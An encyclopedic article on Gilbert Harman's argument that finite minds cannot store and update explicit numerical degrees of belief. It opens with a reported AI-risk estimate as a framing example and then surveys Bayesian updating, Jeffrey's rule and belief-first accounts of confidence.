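# Harman's objection that people lack explicit numerical degrees of belief

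## Belief, degrees of belief and explicit representation

Gilbert Harman (1938–2021), an American philosopher at Princeton University, argued in *Change in View* (1986, reprinted in part in 2008) that people reason with beliefs that they either hold or do not hold. In his view, they do not keep a probability for each proposition and adjust it as evidence comes in, because doing so would be too complicated for a finite mind. The argument is an objection to Bayesian epistemology, a family of theories that describe a person's opinions as probabilities and give rules for revising them. It also bears on how to interpret the probabilities that people state for events nobody has ever observed.

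Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly stated a numerical degree of belief in September 2026. Hubinger wrote on the social network X that there was a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. The remark spread widely through reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Within days, the software engineer Jake Gold objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that no data, model or observation supported such figures, and called them "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment".

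Gold's complaint is about the basis for the number, while Harman's work raises a problem about the mind of the person who gives it. Suppose a friend asks a researcher how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the researcher says "10 per cent". The problem is whether anything in the researcher's head had that value a minute earlier. The researcher could have reached a well-founded figure only when asked, or could have held a baseless one for years, so answering Gold's complaint does not resolve Harman's.

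### Two ways of describing an opinion

An outright belief is all-or-nothing, in that a person either takes a proposition to be true or does not. Someone who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven simply plans the evening around it. A degree of belief, also called a credence, is how confident a person is in a proposition, and theorists often model it as a number from 0 to 1.

Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, compares reasoning with outright beliefs and reasoning with degrees of belief. In her example, Waltraud is choosing between Friday and Saturday for a birthday party and wants as many as possible of her three friends to come. Each is free on exactly one of the two days. In the first version, she has outright beliefs: Franz and Hinz are free on Saturday, and Kunz is free on Friday. She therefore picks Saturday. In the second version, her friends were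 vague, and she has confidence of 0.7 that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.7 that Kunz is free on Friday, and 0.6 that Hinz is free on Saturday. Franz and Kunz cancel out, so Hinz makes the difference. (In numbers, she can expect 1.6 friends on Saturday and 1.4 on Friday.) She picks Saturday again, but without an outright belief about which day any friend is free. Staffel thinks the second version is as plain a case of reasoning as the first, a claim that Harman's argument puts in doubt.

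Outright belief doesn't capture how confident a person is. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Michael Titelbaum describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes every time she drives to work, but she would not bet it on fusion. When she reads about a new difficulty in reactor design, she becomes a little less sure that fusion is viable, though she still believes it. Recording only whether she believes each claim would miss both this change and the difference between her confidence in the brakes and in fusion.

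### The probability rules

Bayesians go further than saying that confidence varies. They hold that a rational person's degrees of belief fit the mathematics of probability, which the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reduced to three axioms in 1933. Writing P(A) for the probability of a proposition A:

- P(A) is never less than 0.
- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

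It follows that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. A researcher with a degree of belief of 0.1 that there will be a catastrophe is committed to a degree of belief of 0.9 that there will not be one.

The axioms constrain a person's opinions at a single moment. For change over time Bayesians add conditionalization: on learning E, the new probability of A is the old probability of A given E. The standard definition of "A given E" is a ratio,

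P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E),

which makes sense whenever P(E) is above 0.

In Staffel's example of a race between four horses, a spectator initially gives Aristotle a 0.4 chance of winning, Bacon 0.3, and Confucius and Descartes 0.15 each. A trustworthy source then reveals that Aristotle definitely will not win. The earlier probability that Aristotle would lose was 0.6, so Bacon's new probability is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and Confucius and Descartes go to 0.15/0.6 = 0.25 each. This update divides Aristotle's 0.4 among the other three horses in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

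This update is easy because Bacon can win only if Aristotle loses. The probability that Bacon wins and Aristotle loses is therefore just the probability that Bacon wins, which the spectator already has. Most other updates need a combined probability that can't be found this way. A doctor who wants to update on a symptom, for example, needs the probability of the illness together with the symptom, and cannot work that out from the probability of the illness alone. Harman's argument depends on how many of these combined probabilities a person would have to keep.

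### Why Bayesians start from degrees

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave degrees of belief their central place in the essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by its effect on choice. Roughly, if a person is indifferent between a sure £10 and a ticket that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it does not, and each extra pound matters to them as much as the last, then their degree of belief in rain is 10/100, or 0.1. Ramsey also argued that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that would lose money whatever happened. Degrees of belief therefore seemed both to explain action and to provide a standard of rationality.

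Later Bayesians had a further reason, which was that the obvious standards for outright belief can lead to paradox. Titelbaum retells the lottery paradox, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If a fair lottery has sold a million tickets, it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also to believe that some ticket will win, yet those beliefs cannot all be true. Degrees of belief avoid this problem, because one can consistently be 0.999999 confident that any given ticket will lose and certain that one of them will win.

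Some philosophers concluded that outright belief was dispensable. On their view, people never simply believe anything short of certainty, and only assign it a higher or lower probability. Harman had already objected in the earlier book *Thought* that, if knowing something requires believing it, this view implies that people know only what is absolutely certain, which is not how anyone ordinarily talks about knowledge. That argument relies on the meaning of "know", and a committed Bayesian can dismiss it. The argument from complexity is harder to dismiss because it concerns what a mind can do.

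### A theory of changing one's mind

*Change in View* is a book about reasoning, by which Harman meant a procedure for revising one's beliefs, by dropping old ones as well as adding new ones. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) wrote, "Reasoning is not argument or proof." Logic is about what follows from what, which doesn't settle how to revise one's beliefs.

Someone might believe that the corner shop opens on Sundays and that today is Sunday. These beliefs imply that the shop is open, but the person finds the door locked. The person should then give up one of the two beliefs, but no rule of logic determines which. Even when a conclusion is acceptable, there may be no point in drawing it, because any set of beliefs has endless consequences and a mind filled with them would have little room for anything else. Harman called this clutter, and avoiding it became one of the principles of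 the book.

Feldman (1989), reviewing *Change in View* for *The Philosophical Review*, lists the other main principles. People should add a belief only if they have an interest in whether it is true. They should try to avoid beliefs that they recognise as inconsistent, should not give up a belief that they could rationally reinstate at once, and should otherwise change as little as they can. The size of a change is the number of explicit beliefs added and dropped. Counting beliefs this way requires each to be either present or absent, so the theory's measure of change assumes that belief is all-or-nothing. Feldman also complains that Harman never makes clear what goal these principles serve, and reports Harman's remark that it is hard to say whether the theory is normative or descriptive. This uncertainty also affects the objection to Bayesianism, because the claim that people do not reason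 with probabilities needs different evidence from the claim that they should not try to.

This is also why conditionalization matters more to Harman than the axioms do. The axioms resemble logic in that they specify which combinations of opinions are coherent. Conditionalization is a rule for revising opinions, so it competes directly with Harman's principles. Some Bayesians would deny that the two compete. Staffel notes that certain authors treat Bayesianism as a logic of degrees of belief, and on that reading it is no more about human reasoning than modus ponens is.

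### Explicit and implicit

In *Change in View*, Harman supposes that explicit belief is all-or-nothing, meaning that "an appropriate 'representation' is either in one's 'memory' or not" (the scare quotes are his). An explicit belief involves its own mental representation, with the same content as the belief, which the person can use and change in reasoning. An implicit belief has no such representation, but the person could, for example, easily infer it from their explicit beliefs.

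Harman mostly uses sums as examples. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, though hardly anyone has ever stored it. In *Is There Mental Representation?*, Harman points out that people asked for the total can say "107" at once without having explicitly represented the sum before. Similarly, Staffel, who has two siblings, implicitly believes that she does not have 12,546. To use that belief in reasoning, she would first have to infer it, which makes it explicit, though the representation need only last a few seconds.

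So a quick answer, whether "107" or "10 per cent", does not show that the answer was already stored in memory. The cases differ, though, because arithmetic fixes 107, while it is far from obvious that a researcher's stored beliefs about AI fix 10 per cent rather than 5 or 20. If they do not, nobody could have inferred the figure from them, and if it was implicit anywhere, it was in how the researcher was disposed to act.

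An explicit belief need not be conscious. A person's home address stays in memory all day, though the person rarely thinks about it. The objection also assumes that minds contain explicit representations at all, an assumption Harman had worried about. He could find only what he called a weak sort of reason for it: in common-sense explanations, people act because of beliefs and desires that really cause things, and no clearly better account was available. A reader who doubts that memory holds anything like a stock of separate sentences will disagree with the objection before reaching its arithmetic.

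### Four claims about confidence

"People have degrees of belief" can mean any of the following:

- People are more confident of some things than of others.
- Their confidence has numerical values, so that there is a fact about whether it is 0.1 or 0.2.
- They store these values in memory.
- They reason by changing the stored values.

One can accept the start of this list and stop at any point. Titelbaum observes that the Beatles were better than the Monkees, but not by any numerical amount. Likewise, someone might be more confident that a party will lose an election than that it will win, with no fact about how much more. Someone who accepts numerical values need not accept that people store them. To the complaint that people "don't have numbers in their heads", Titelbaum replies that one can measure the temperature of a gas although its molecules do not fly around with numbers pinned to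 them. This is a good defence of using numbers to describe people, but it does not support the claim that Harman's objection counts against, which is that people store the numbers and compute with them.

Harman says that people are more confident of some things than of others. *Change in View* mentions being somewhat inclined to believe something, being unsure what to believe, and being quite confident that something is not so. It also allows that implicit belief comes in degrees, according to how easily one can make the inference. This ease is not the same as confidence, since a person may be entirely sure of a sum that took ten minutes. Harman's argument can leave open whether confidence has numerical values. He denies that people generally store such values and reason by changing them. Two years before the book, he had written, "Finite creatures like us cannot operate probabilistically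 except in very special cases".

The exception leaves room for card players and actuaries, but it also makes it important to distinguish a degree of belief from an outright belief about a probability. Staffel insists that being 0.7 confident that it will rain is different from believing that the probability of rain is 0.7, and that a person can have the confidence while being unsure what the probability is. The number measures the first attitude but is part of what the person believes in the second, like the number in "the bus leaves at eleven", and Harman accepts that people can store beliefs of that kind. A researcher who has given the same figure at every conference for two years very probably has something in memory, but it may only be the sentence "my number is 10 per cent", which can stay the same while the researcher's actual confidence changes with the news.

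## Harman's argument, step by step

A researcher who kept the number 0.1 in memory, and moved it up or down with each piece of news, would be doing what Harman thinks people generally cannot do. His reasons are in chapter 3 of *Change in View*, and Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, describes that part of the case as relatively informal. Written out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

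1. If people reasoned by changing explicit degrees of belief, they would need a rule for changing them, such as conditionalization.
2. To be ready for new evidence, they would already have to hold probabilities for combinations of the proposition in question with the possible evidence.
3. The number of combinations doubles with each further possible item of evidence.
4. Finite minds cannot store or process so many.
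5. So the principles that people follow in revising their beliefs operate on outright beliefs.

On page 27, Harman states the conclusion as something the book will assume. In the passage Greco quotes, Harman says that people follow principles for all-or-nothing belief because making "extensive use of probabilities" would be "too complicated for mere finite beings". The word "extensive" allows for outright beliefs about probabilities, which Harman had set aside on page 22 as "a few special cases".

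### Why the numbers must be there in advance

Anyone who stores a degree of belief needs a way to change it when evidence comes in. Conditionalization is the best-known way, but Harman's argument doesn't depend on it specifically. He relies on a more general rule, from the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that also covers evidence a person is unsure of.

One can already object to this step. Greco reports that philosophers sympathetic to Bayesianism have tended to treat conditionalization as an ideal that people's reasoning can approximate to varying degrees, not as a procedure anyone carries out. Others follow Ramsey and read degrees of belief off a person's choices. On that view, people need not store numbers in their heads for a rule to update.

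To carry out the procedure, a person who learns E must set the new probability of A to P(A and E) / P(E), using probabilities assigned before learning E. Probabilities assigned afterwards don't help, because once E is certain, "A and E" is exactly as probable as A, and the probability of A is what the person is trying to find. Harman therefore claims that for each proposition one wants to update, "one must have already assigned probabilities to various conjunctions" of it with the possible evidence (p. 25, quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*). Greco says that a person who can conditionalize has anticipated the evidence and formed a contingency plan for it. Someone who gave E a probability of 0 has no such plan, because the ratio would require dividing by 0.

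People generally can't work out the combined figure from simpler ones when the evidence arrives. Suppose a doctor has records of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had measles. Of those 100, 80 had a fever and 80 had a rash. Of the other 900, 90 had a fever and 90 had a rash. A similar patient then comes in with both symptoms. Between 60 and 80 of the measles patients must have had both, as could anywhere from none to 90 of the others. So the probability that the new patient has measles could be as low as 60/150, or 0.4, or as high as 1. To narrow this range, the doctor needs a separate record of how often the two symptoms occurred together, with measles and without it.

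Jeffrey makes a similar point with a numerical example in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. If someone has a degree of belief of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, the laws of probability require only that their degree of belief in "A and B" lie between 0.1 and 0.3. But Jeffrey, unlike Harman, concludes that a Bayesian need not choose a figure in that range. He represents a person's opinions by a set of probability functions, each compatible with the person's preferences, and such a set can leave the probability of a conjunction open. He therefore denies that people must already hold a number for each combination. One drawback is that someone who starts with a definite figure for A can end up with a range after learning B, since the probability of A given B could be anything from 0.125 to 0.375.

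### Counting the combinations

Harman considers conjunctions of a proposition with "one or more of the possible evidence propositions", and the number of probabilities needed grows so quickly because of the "or more". Someone who will only ever learn one of thirty possible items needs thirty combined probabilities for each proposition. Someone who might learn two of them needs 465, thirty for the single items and 435 for the pairs. People learn far more than two things and can't tell in advance which, so they would need a probability for every combination.

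A possible item of evidence may turn out true or false, so one item gives two cases to prepare for. Each further item doubles the number of cases, because it can be true or false whatever the others are. With n items there are 2^n cases. Ten items give 1,024, twenty give 1,048,576 and thirty give 1,073,741,824.

Each proposition needs its own set of probabilities. A doctor who tracked thirty possible symptoms and test results would need about a billion probabilities for measles, another billion for scarlet fever, and so on for every diagnosis open to revision. The doctor would also need a set for the symptoms and test results alone, to supply the P(E) in each ratio.

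Feldman bases the argument mainly on the conjunctions themselves, saying that not all of them "could be represented in one's head". If an explicit degree of belief involves a representation of its proposition, the doctor would have to store something like "measles, with fever and a rash but no cough" as well as its probability. With thirty items, each of the billion entries would be a sentence thirty clauses long, unless the mind had some shorter code.

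Millgram uses a larger set, taking n to be the number of propositions in a person's whole system of beliefs, because a conclusion reached today can be used as evidence later. One joint distribution would then be enough to update all of them, but a person with only 300 beliefs would need about 2 × 10^90 numbers to specify it. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80.

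How many propositions a Bayesian has to include depends partly on another principle, regularity, which forbids giving any coherent hypothesis a probability of 0. The philosopher David Lewis defended a version of it by arguing that someone who violated it and learned by conditionalization would refuse to believe certain things whatever the evidence. Greco points out that regularity makes the space of possibilities vast, since even the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat must have a probability above 0. Greco thinks that Harman's argument counts against a Bayesianism that includes regularity, and that a Bayesian can give regularity up.

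The doubling is simple arithmetic, so critics look for ways to avoid its consequences. A Bayesian network, for example, needs far fewer stored numbers when most propositions bear directly on only a few others. Greco prefers the American statistician Leonard Savage's idea that people confine a decision to a "small world", a simplified problem that leaves out most possibilities. A small world with five items of evidence has 32 combinations.

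### Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence

Conditionalization applies when a person becomes certain of E, which often doesn't happen. Jeffrey writes that "the senses are not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences for people to condition on. He takes an example from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, in which a listener is about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. After hearing the voice, the listener is about 0.9 confident that it is Gielgud. Something definite in the sound justified the change, but the listener can't put it into words, and so has no sentence E to conditionalize on.

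Jeffrey's rule starts instead from the listener's new opinion about who is reading. It divides the possibilities into cells, C1, C2 and so on, exactly one of which is true. For any proposition A, then,

new P(A) = P(A given C1) × new P(C1) + P(A given C2) × new P(C2) + …

with one term for each cell. Here the cells are "the reader is Olivier" and "the reader is Gielgud". Let A be the proposition that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Jeffrey says only that the listener thinks this likely of Olivier and unlikely of Gielgud, so take 0.9 and 0.1 as illustrative figures. Before the recording plays, the probability of A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Afterwards it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

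The rule gives the right answer provided that the experience doesn't change the probability of A given any cell, a condition Jeffrey calls rigidity. The condition holds here because the sound of the voice gave the listener no new information about whom either actor had loved. Conditionalization is the special case in which one cell ends up with a probability of 1.

A sum with two terms is easy to compute, but the sum can become much longer when an experience changes a person's confidence in many propositions at once. Someone who comes home to a dark house might become a little more confident that there has been a power cut, a little less confident that their partner is in, and a little more confident that the food in the freezer is thawing. If no simpler division satisfies rigidity, the cells have to be all the combinations of truth and falsity among these propositions. Three propositions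 then make eight cells, ten make 1,024, and n make 2^n, so the sum for the new probability of A has 2^n terms. The person also needs a new probability for each cell before calculating the sum.

Jeffrey did not think that people should use the rule on the finest possible division. If A is one of the n propositions, each cell settles whether A is true, so P(A given the cell) is always 1 or 0, and the rule only adds up the new probabilities of the cells in which A is true. The hard part would be finding those new probabilities, and this, in Jeffrey's words, "is simply to start over from scratch". A division has to be coarser to be useful to a human being. Millgram notes that one of Jeffrey's own illustrations, with three propositions, needs only three cells, not eight. Three cells are enough when exactly one of three propositions can be true.

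So the sum with 2^n terms is the rule's worst case. The argument applies to ordinary life only if cases close to the worst are common there, and the formula does not show that they are.

### Limits on memory and limits on time

In his 1984 article, Harman wrote that using probability "can involve an exponential explosion in memory and computation required". According to Millgram, storing a probability for every conjunction would take exponential memory, and carrying out the sum in Jeffrey's rule would take exponential time.

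A task can require little memory and still take too long to carry out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. But as Greco observes, neither people nor computers can find that move by working through the whole tree of possible games.

With a complete table of combined probabilities, by contrast, the main obstacle is memory, as long as the evidence is certain. For every combination of thirty symptoms, including partial ones, a doctor's table would give the probability that the combination occurs with measles and the probability that it occurs at all. On learning that a patient had a fever and a rash, the doctor would look up the two entries for those symptoms and divide the first by the second to get the probability of measles. The table would not need rewriting, provided the doctor remembered the evidence so far. If the patient then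 began to cough, the doctor could look up fever, rash and cough together in the same table. Storing only the complete combinations, which specify all thirty symptoms, would save space but take more time, because the doctor would have to add up the entries for the roughly 268 million combinations that include both a fever and a rash.

Updating by Jeffrey's rule could take too long even for someone with enough memory. At one term a second, a single update would take 17 minutes for ten propositions, 12 days for twenty and 34 years for thirty. A brain that worked a million times faster would need only about 18 minutes for thirty propositions, but about 36 years for fifty.

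The strength of the claim about finite minds also matters. Millgram calls a problem hard in practice if a bigger, faster computer would solve it, and hard in principle if even a computer the size of the universe, running until the universe's end, would not. Handling thirty items of evidence is hard only in practice, because an ordinary laptop can hold the billion or so numbers required. The problem becomes hard in principle as evidence accumulates, because each additional item doubles the memory needed.

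Millgram reads Harman as making the stronger claim, and the phrase "mere finite beings" supports this reading, since computers are finite too. But a weaker claim would be enough for a conclusion about people. If people cannot store a billion explicit probabilities, they do not update in this way, even if a large computer could. This argument would need evidence about how much human memory holds and in what form, which the count of combinations doesn't provide.

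Critics can accept that people cannot update exactly and still reply that they only need to update approximately. Greco appeals to computer scientists' work on approximate inference, which aims to get close to the exact probabilities with a manageable amount of computation.

### What people do and what they should do

Harman's conclusion on page 27 is about "the principles of revision we follow", which sounds like a description of people. Millgram nevertheless takes the argument to be about how belief revision should work, with one method being too hard and its rival therefore having to be the rational one. Feldman places Harman's theory somewhere between descriptive and normative. He says it "seems primarily normative", but that Harman has framed its rules with human limitations clearly in mind.

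Harman had two reasons for not choosing between a descriptive and a normative account of reasoning. As Millgram quotes him, he thought it hard to find convincing normative principles without looking at how people actually reason. He also thought that any description of reasoning has to idealize, and that idealizing is always normative to some extent. For instance, a psychologist who describes how people add will usually leave out the times they forgot to carry the one, and so treats those as mistakes.

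The difficulty of updating supports the descriptive reading more directly. If people cannot keep all these probabilities, then they don't keep them, and this inference needs no principle about rationality. But it shows only that people do not maintain a large stock of explicit degrees of belief by conditionalization or by Jeffrey's rule in its most general form. They might still have explicit degrees of belief of a kind that is easier to update. For example, a person could sort propositions into "doubtful", "likely" and "nearly certain", and move them between groups by rules of thumb.

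To conclude that people reason with outright beliefs, Harman has to rule out alternatives like this one. He also has to show that revising outright beliefs is manageable, and that outright beliefs can account for the obvious differences in people's confidence. Showing that one method is too hard doesn't establish that a particular alternative is feasible, or that it is the best one left. Millgram makes this general point about another of Harman's arguments, which favours one theory of justification because its rival would demand too much record-keeping.

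The normative reading needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. It would then follow that people need not update a vast body of probabilities, but not that they should rely on outright belief instead. The conclusion also applies only to beings with limits like ours. Millgram takes the words "mere finite beings" to imply that other beings might do better to rely on probabilities, and a Bayesian who offers conditionalization as an ideal could agree. They would still disagree about whether such an ideal is any guide for people who can't carry it out. Millgram also doubts that difficulty can make a method rational, since one could then excuse almost any mistake as the best its maker could manage.

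Harman (2011) makes a more modest, normative argument in *Notes on Practical Reasoning*. He argues that checking one's beliefs and probability assignments for consistency and coherence is computationally intractable, and concludes that it is not normally rational to devote significant resources to it. Even someone who has found an incoherence may have better things to do than repair it immediately. A person planning a wedding who notices that their probabilities for rain, sun and cloud add up to 1.1 can reasonably go on phoning caterers. This argument is about whether checking is worth the effort, and it is easier to accept than the claim that people could not do the checking if they tried. But Harman applies it to outright beliefs as well as to probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

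## How all-or-nothing beliefs could account for confidence

Someone may believe both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that their car is still where they left it yesterday, but be much surer of the sum. Harman accepts such differences in *Change in View*, so he has to explain them using all-or-nothing beliefs. He can appeal to how hard a belief would be to give up, and to outright beliefs about probabilities.

### Strength of belief

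Harman guesses that the strength of a belief is a by-product of the rules people use to revise their beliefs, not something they store. On this view, a person believes P more strongly than Q if P would be harder to give up, perhaps because giving it up would force a larger revision. A passenger who learns that the train leaves from platform 4, not platform 3, changes one belief. Giving up the belief that Paris is in France would force the same passenger to give up many others. The passenger therefore believes more strongly that Paris is in France, but need not have stored a number for either belief.

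People can have some confidence in a claim without believing it. Suppose someone has tossed a coin thousands of times and believes that its probability of landing heads is one half. Ten heads in a row would not shake this belief, so it is very strong. Yet the person is only moderately confident that the next toss will land heads. They do not believe that it will, so they have no belief in heads whose strength could account for that confidence.

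Now suppose the coin is bent and nobody knows which way. A person who treats every possible bias as equally likely also starts with a probability of one half for heads, but raises it to 11/12 after ten heads in a row. Before the first toss, the person is equally confident of heads with either coin, but the two probability judgements differ greatly in strength. Strength is therefore different from how likely a person thinks heads is, though it captures something real that the figure of 0.5 omits.

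Strength is also hard to use for ordering propositions that a person neither believes nor disbelieves. Disbelieved propositions can be ordered by how hard it would be to give up believing not-P. But in *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) imagine someone who has no belief about whether the number of ducks is even, or about whether a die will land on 2 or 3, but is more confident of the first. Harman's measure of change, which counts the beliefs added and dropped, can't explain this difference, because starting to believe either proposition would add one belief. A finer measure would have to include how much more evidence the person would need in each case, which comes close to assuming the degrees that strength was supposed to explain.

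Deriving numbers from strength is harder still. Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, considered a rule that a revision should not add more beliefs than explanations. Suppose Albert says that Jack is a philosopher. A listener naturally infers that Albert believes this and wants the listener to know it. The listener has added two beliefs but only one explanation, of why Albert spoke, so the rule would forbid a good inference. The researchers gave up the rule and disagreed about whether simple counting could work at all.

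Even a successful count would not behave like a probability. If someone is 0.9 confident of each of ten independent claims, the probability that all ten are true is about 0.35. But by the count, the conjunction is as strong as its weakest member, however long the list, because the person can stop believing the conjunction by giving up only the claim that is easiest to drop.

The philosopher Richard Holton has a different complaint. In his example, someone believes that Brutus is an honourable man and then hears rumours against him. The person still believes this but stops confiding in Brutus and no longer trusts him with delicate tasks. Harman can say that the belief has become easier to give up, but that doesn't explain the caution, because the person would be just as cautious on learning that no more evidence would ever arrive and that the belief was therefore safe from revision.

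### Outright beliefs about probability

The middling confidence in heads might be the outright belief that heads has a probability of one half. Staffel distinguishes such beliefs from degrees of belief, but Moon and Jackson defend a "belief-first" account on which they are the same. On their account, being 0.6 confident of rain is believing that rain is 0.6 likely, and vaguer confidence is a vaguer belief, such as that it will probably rain or that it might.

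Explaining confidence as an all-or-nothing belief about how likely something is requires a suitable sense of "likely". If the word referred to the believer's own degree of belief, the account would be circular. Frequencies don't fit either, because someone can be 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated in Friday's test, to use the philosopher David Christensen's example, without having thought about any group in which four people in ten cheat. Moon and Jackson use epistemic probability, which is roughly how well the evidence supports a proposition. In this sense, Fred can say before doing the multiplication that 567 × 123 is very unlikely to be 69,741, and afterwards that it very likely is.

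Beliefs of this kind can do much of what Bayesians want from degrees of belief. Someone who thinks that p is 0.75 likely, that q is 0.9 likely, and that the two are independent can multiply and conclude that both together are 0.675 likely. Such beliefs can also capture more complicated thoughts. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who thinks it 50 per cent likely that her package has arrived if her postman is at least twice as likely to be back from holiday as the post office is to have lost it. Amy could easily believe this, but it is hard to say which single proposition she would have a degree of belief in.

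Holton notes that people say they believe there is a one in six chance of something, rather than that they have a one-in-six belief in it. This suggests that they hold an all-or-nothing belief about a probability, but he regards it as weak evidence because language may not reflect how minds work.

The belief-first account has a drawback for Harman, though, because storing a probability as part of what someone believes takes as much memory as storing it as a degree of belief. The doctor tracking thirty symptoms would still need about a billion entries for measles. Harman can appeal to explicit beliefs about probability for coins, cards and weather forecasts, but not for everything people are more or less confident about. In the other cases, the belief would have to be vague or formed only when the question comes up.

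Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, suggest that a conditional degree of belief is a belief about probability that a person holds under a supposition. A doctor can suppose that a patient has a rash and judge that measles has a probability of 0.8. On finding the rash, the doctor drops the supposition and keeps the judgement, so updating by conditionalization becomes a case of modus ponens. It seems the doctor could do this on the spot, without a stored table of conditional degrees of belief, but would still need some way to arrive at the 0.8.

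These conditionals don't quite follow ordinary logic. If a couple has two children and at least one is a girl, the probability that both are girls is 1/3. If the elder is a girl, the probability is 1/2, and the same is true if the younger is, so arguing by cases would wrongly give 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that this form of argument fails here. A person whose outright beliefs include the numbers must therefore still follow the rules of probability when reasoning with them.

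Buchanan and Dogramaci also disagree with Moon and Jackson about whose evidence matters. Suppose one forecaster is 75 per cent confident of rain and another, with different data, is 25 per cent confident. If each has a belief about what their own evidence supports, both beliefs could be true, yet the forecasters seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that neither belief is about evidence, just as a child who thinks it is noon has no belief about time zones. Anyone assessing the two forecasts should use the evidence they themselves have, and by that standard at most one forecast is right.

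### Settling a question

Holton agrees with Harman that people reason mainly with outright beliefs, and he explains why by comparing beliefs with intentions. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions serve as fixed points for further planning. Holton imagines two families. One is always on the phone and leaves every arrangement open until the last minute. Its members can adapt to anything, but they often get muddled because they have to keep track of who might be collecting which child. The other family agrees on a plan in the morning and sticks to it, so its members know where they are supposed to be, though they miss some opportunities.

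A creature that never settled its uncertainties would have to keep track of every possibility and its probability. Forming an outright belief settles the question, so a person can plan on the answer. Holton supposes that evolution gave people minds that work this way, and he doesn't think they choose to believe things because it is convenient.

Closing a question saves effort only if it stays closed for a while. Someone who has chosen a restaurant after reading reviews should reconsider if there is a salmonella outbreak, but not because of one more review. Holton thinks that beliefs, too, should resist minor new evidence. This gives Harman's notion of strength a purpose, since a belief that is very easy to give up is of little use for planning.

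Sometimes a person can't settle a question, such as whether a friend will turn up, and so makes plans for both cases. Holton calls this partial belief, and defines it as treating both p and not-p as live possibilities. It need not involve a number, or even a view about which is more likely. A person can also believe that something has some probability without partially believing it. For example, they may accept that there is some chance of a meteor destroying the city tomorrow, yet ignore it in every plan they make. Moon and Jackson would count this as a tiny degree of belief, but Holton would not. Holton doubts that people have degrees of belief in the Bayesian sense at all.

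Holton can thus explain why the person becomes cautious about Brutus, because dishonour is now a live possibility. But a possibility is either live or not, so this doesn't distinguish slight distrust from strong distrust. Holton would need to add something, perhaps a belief about how likely Brutus is to betray a secret.

### Confidence without the concept of probability

The philosopher Keith Frankish objects that people describe children and animals as more or less confident of things, although neither has the concept of probability. If they can be confident without that concept, their confidence cannot consist in beliefs about probability.

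Moon and Jackson answer that the concepts can be very simple. A young child can think that Sally is probably at the shops and that she can't be at the North Pole. They borrow an example from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who remarks of a dog coming towards him, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone." To think this, Fido would need some concept of what might happen, but he wouldn't need the concept of being compatible with what one knows, even if a philosopher would analyse "might" that way.

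Bees are a harder case. Suppose bees always check a place where they find nectar 90% of the time before one where they find it half the time. Moon and Jackson attribute this to mechanisms inside the bee, much as a reflex pulls a person's hand off a hot stove before the person has any belief about the heat. They suggest that anyone reluctant to credit bees with a concept of probability should be equally reluctant to call them confident. This position is consistent, but it depends on intuitions about when to call an animal confident. Someone who thinks a dog can hesitate between two doors without thinking about what is likely has no reason to change their mind.

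Moon accepts the belief-first account, but Jackson, who helped to defend it, does not. Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, gives an objection that applies to adults too. Sally tells her mother a tangled story about what he said that she said that she knows he believes. Her mother can only just follow the story and is moderately confident that it is true. Jackson argues that a sentence could be so close to the limit of the mother's understanding that adding "it is probable that" would make it too complicated for her to grasp. She could then be confident that the sentence is true without believing that it is probable.

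Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we would normally report the mother's confidence by saying that she thinks the story is probably true, so Jackson is assuming what she needs to show. Jackson's definition of such a sentence is also so strict that a mother who could understand nothing more complicated could not understand its negation, and so could believe the story but not that it was false. Jackson concedes that the real mother could probably understand a negation, but Jackson's argument needs only one possible case.

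### Being unsure of a probability

A person can believe that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain and be only 80 per cent sure of that figure. If being 80 per cent sure is another belief about probability, the person must also believe that there is an 80 per cent chance that the first belief is correct. One can then ask how sure they are of this second belief, and so on without end. No finite mind could hold all those beliefs explicitly.

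The regress starts only if every belief needs a further belief about how likely it is to be true. Someone who reasons with outright beliefs can stop at any level. The levels can often be combined into one. For example, someone who thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the probability of rain is 0.3, and a 0.2 chance that it is 0.6, can average the two and believe that the probability is 0.36. Two people may both believe that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, but one may be surer of the figure. Harman can explain this difference by the strength of their beliefs, because the surer person would take more persuading to change the figure.

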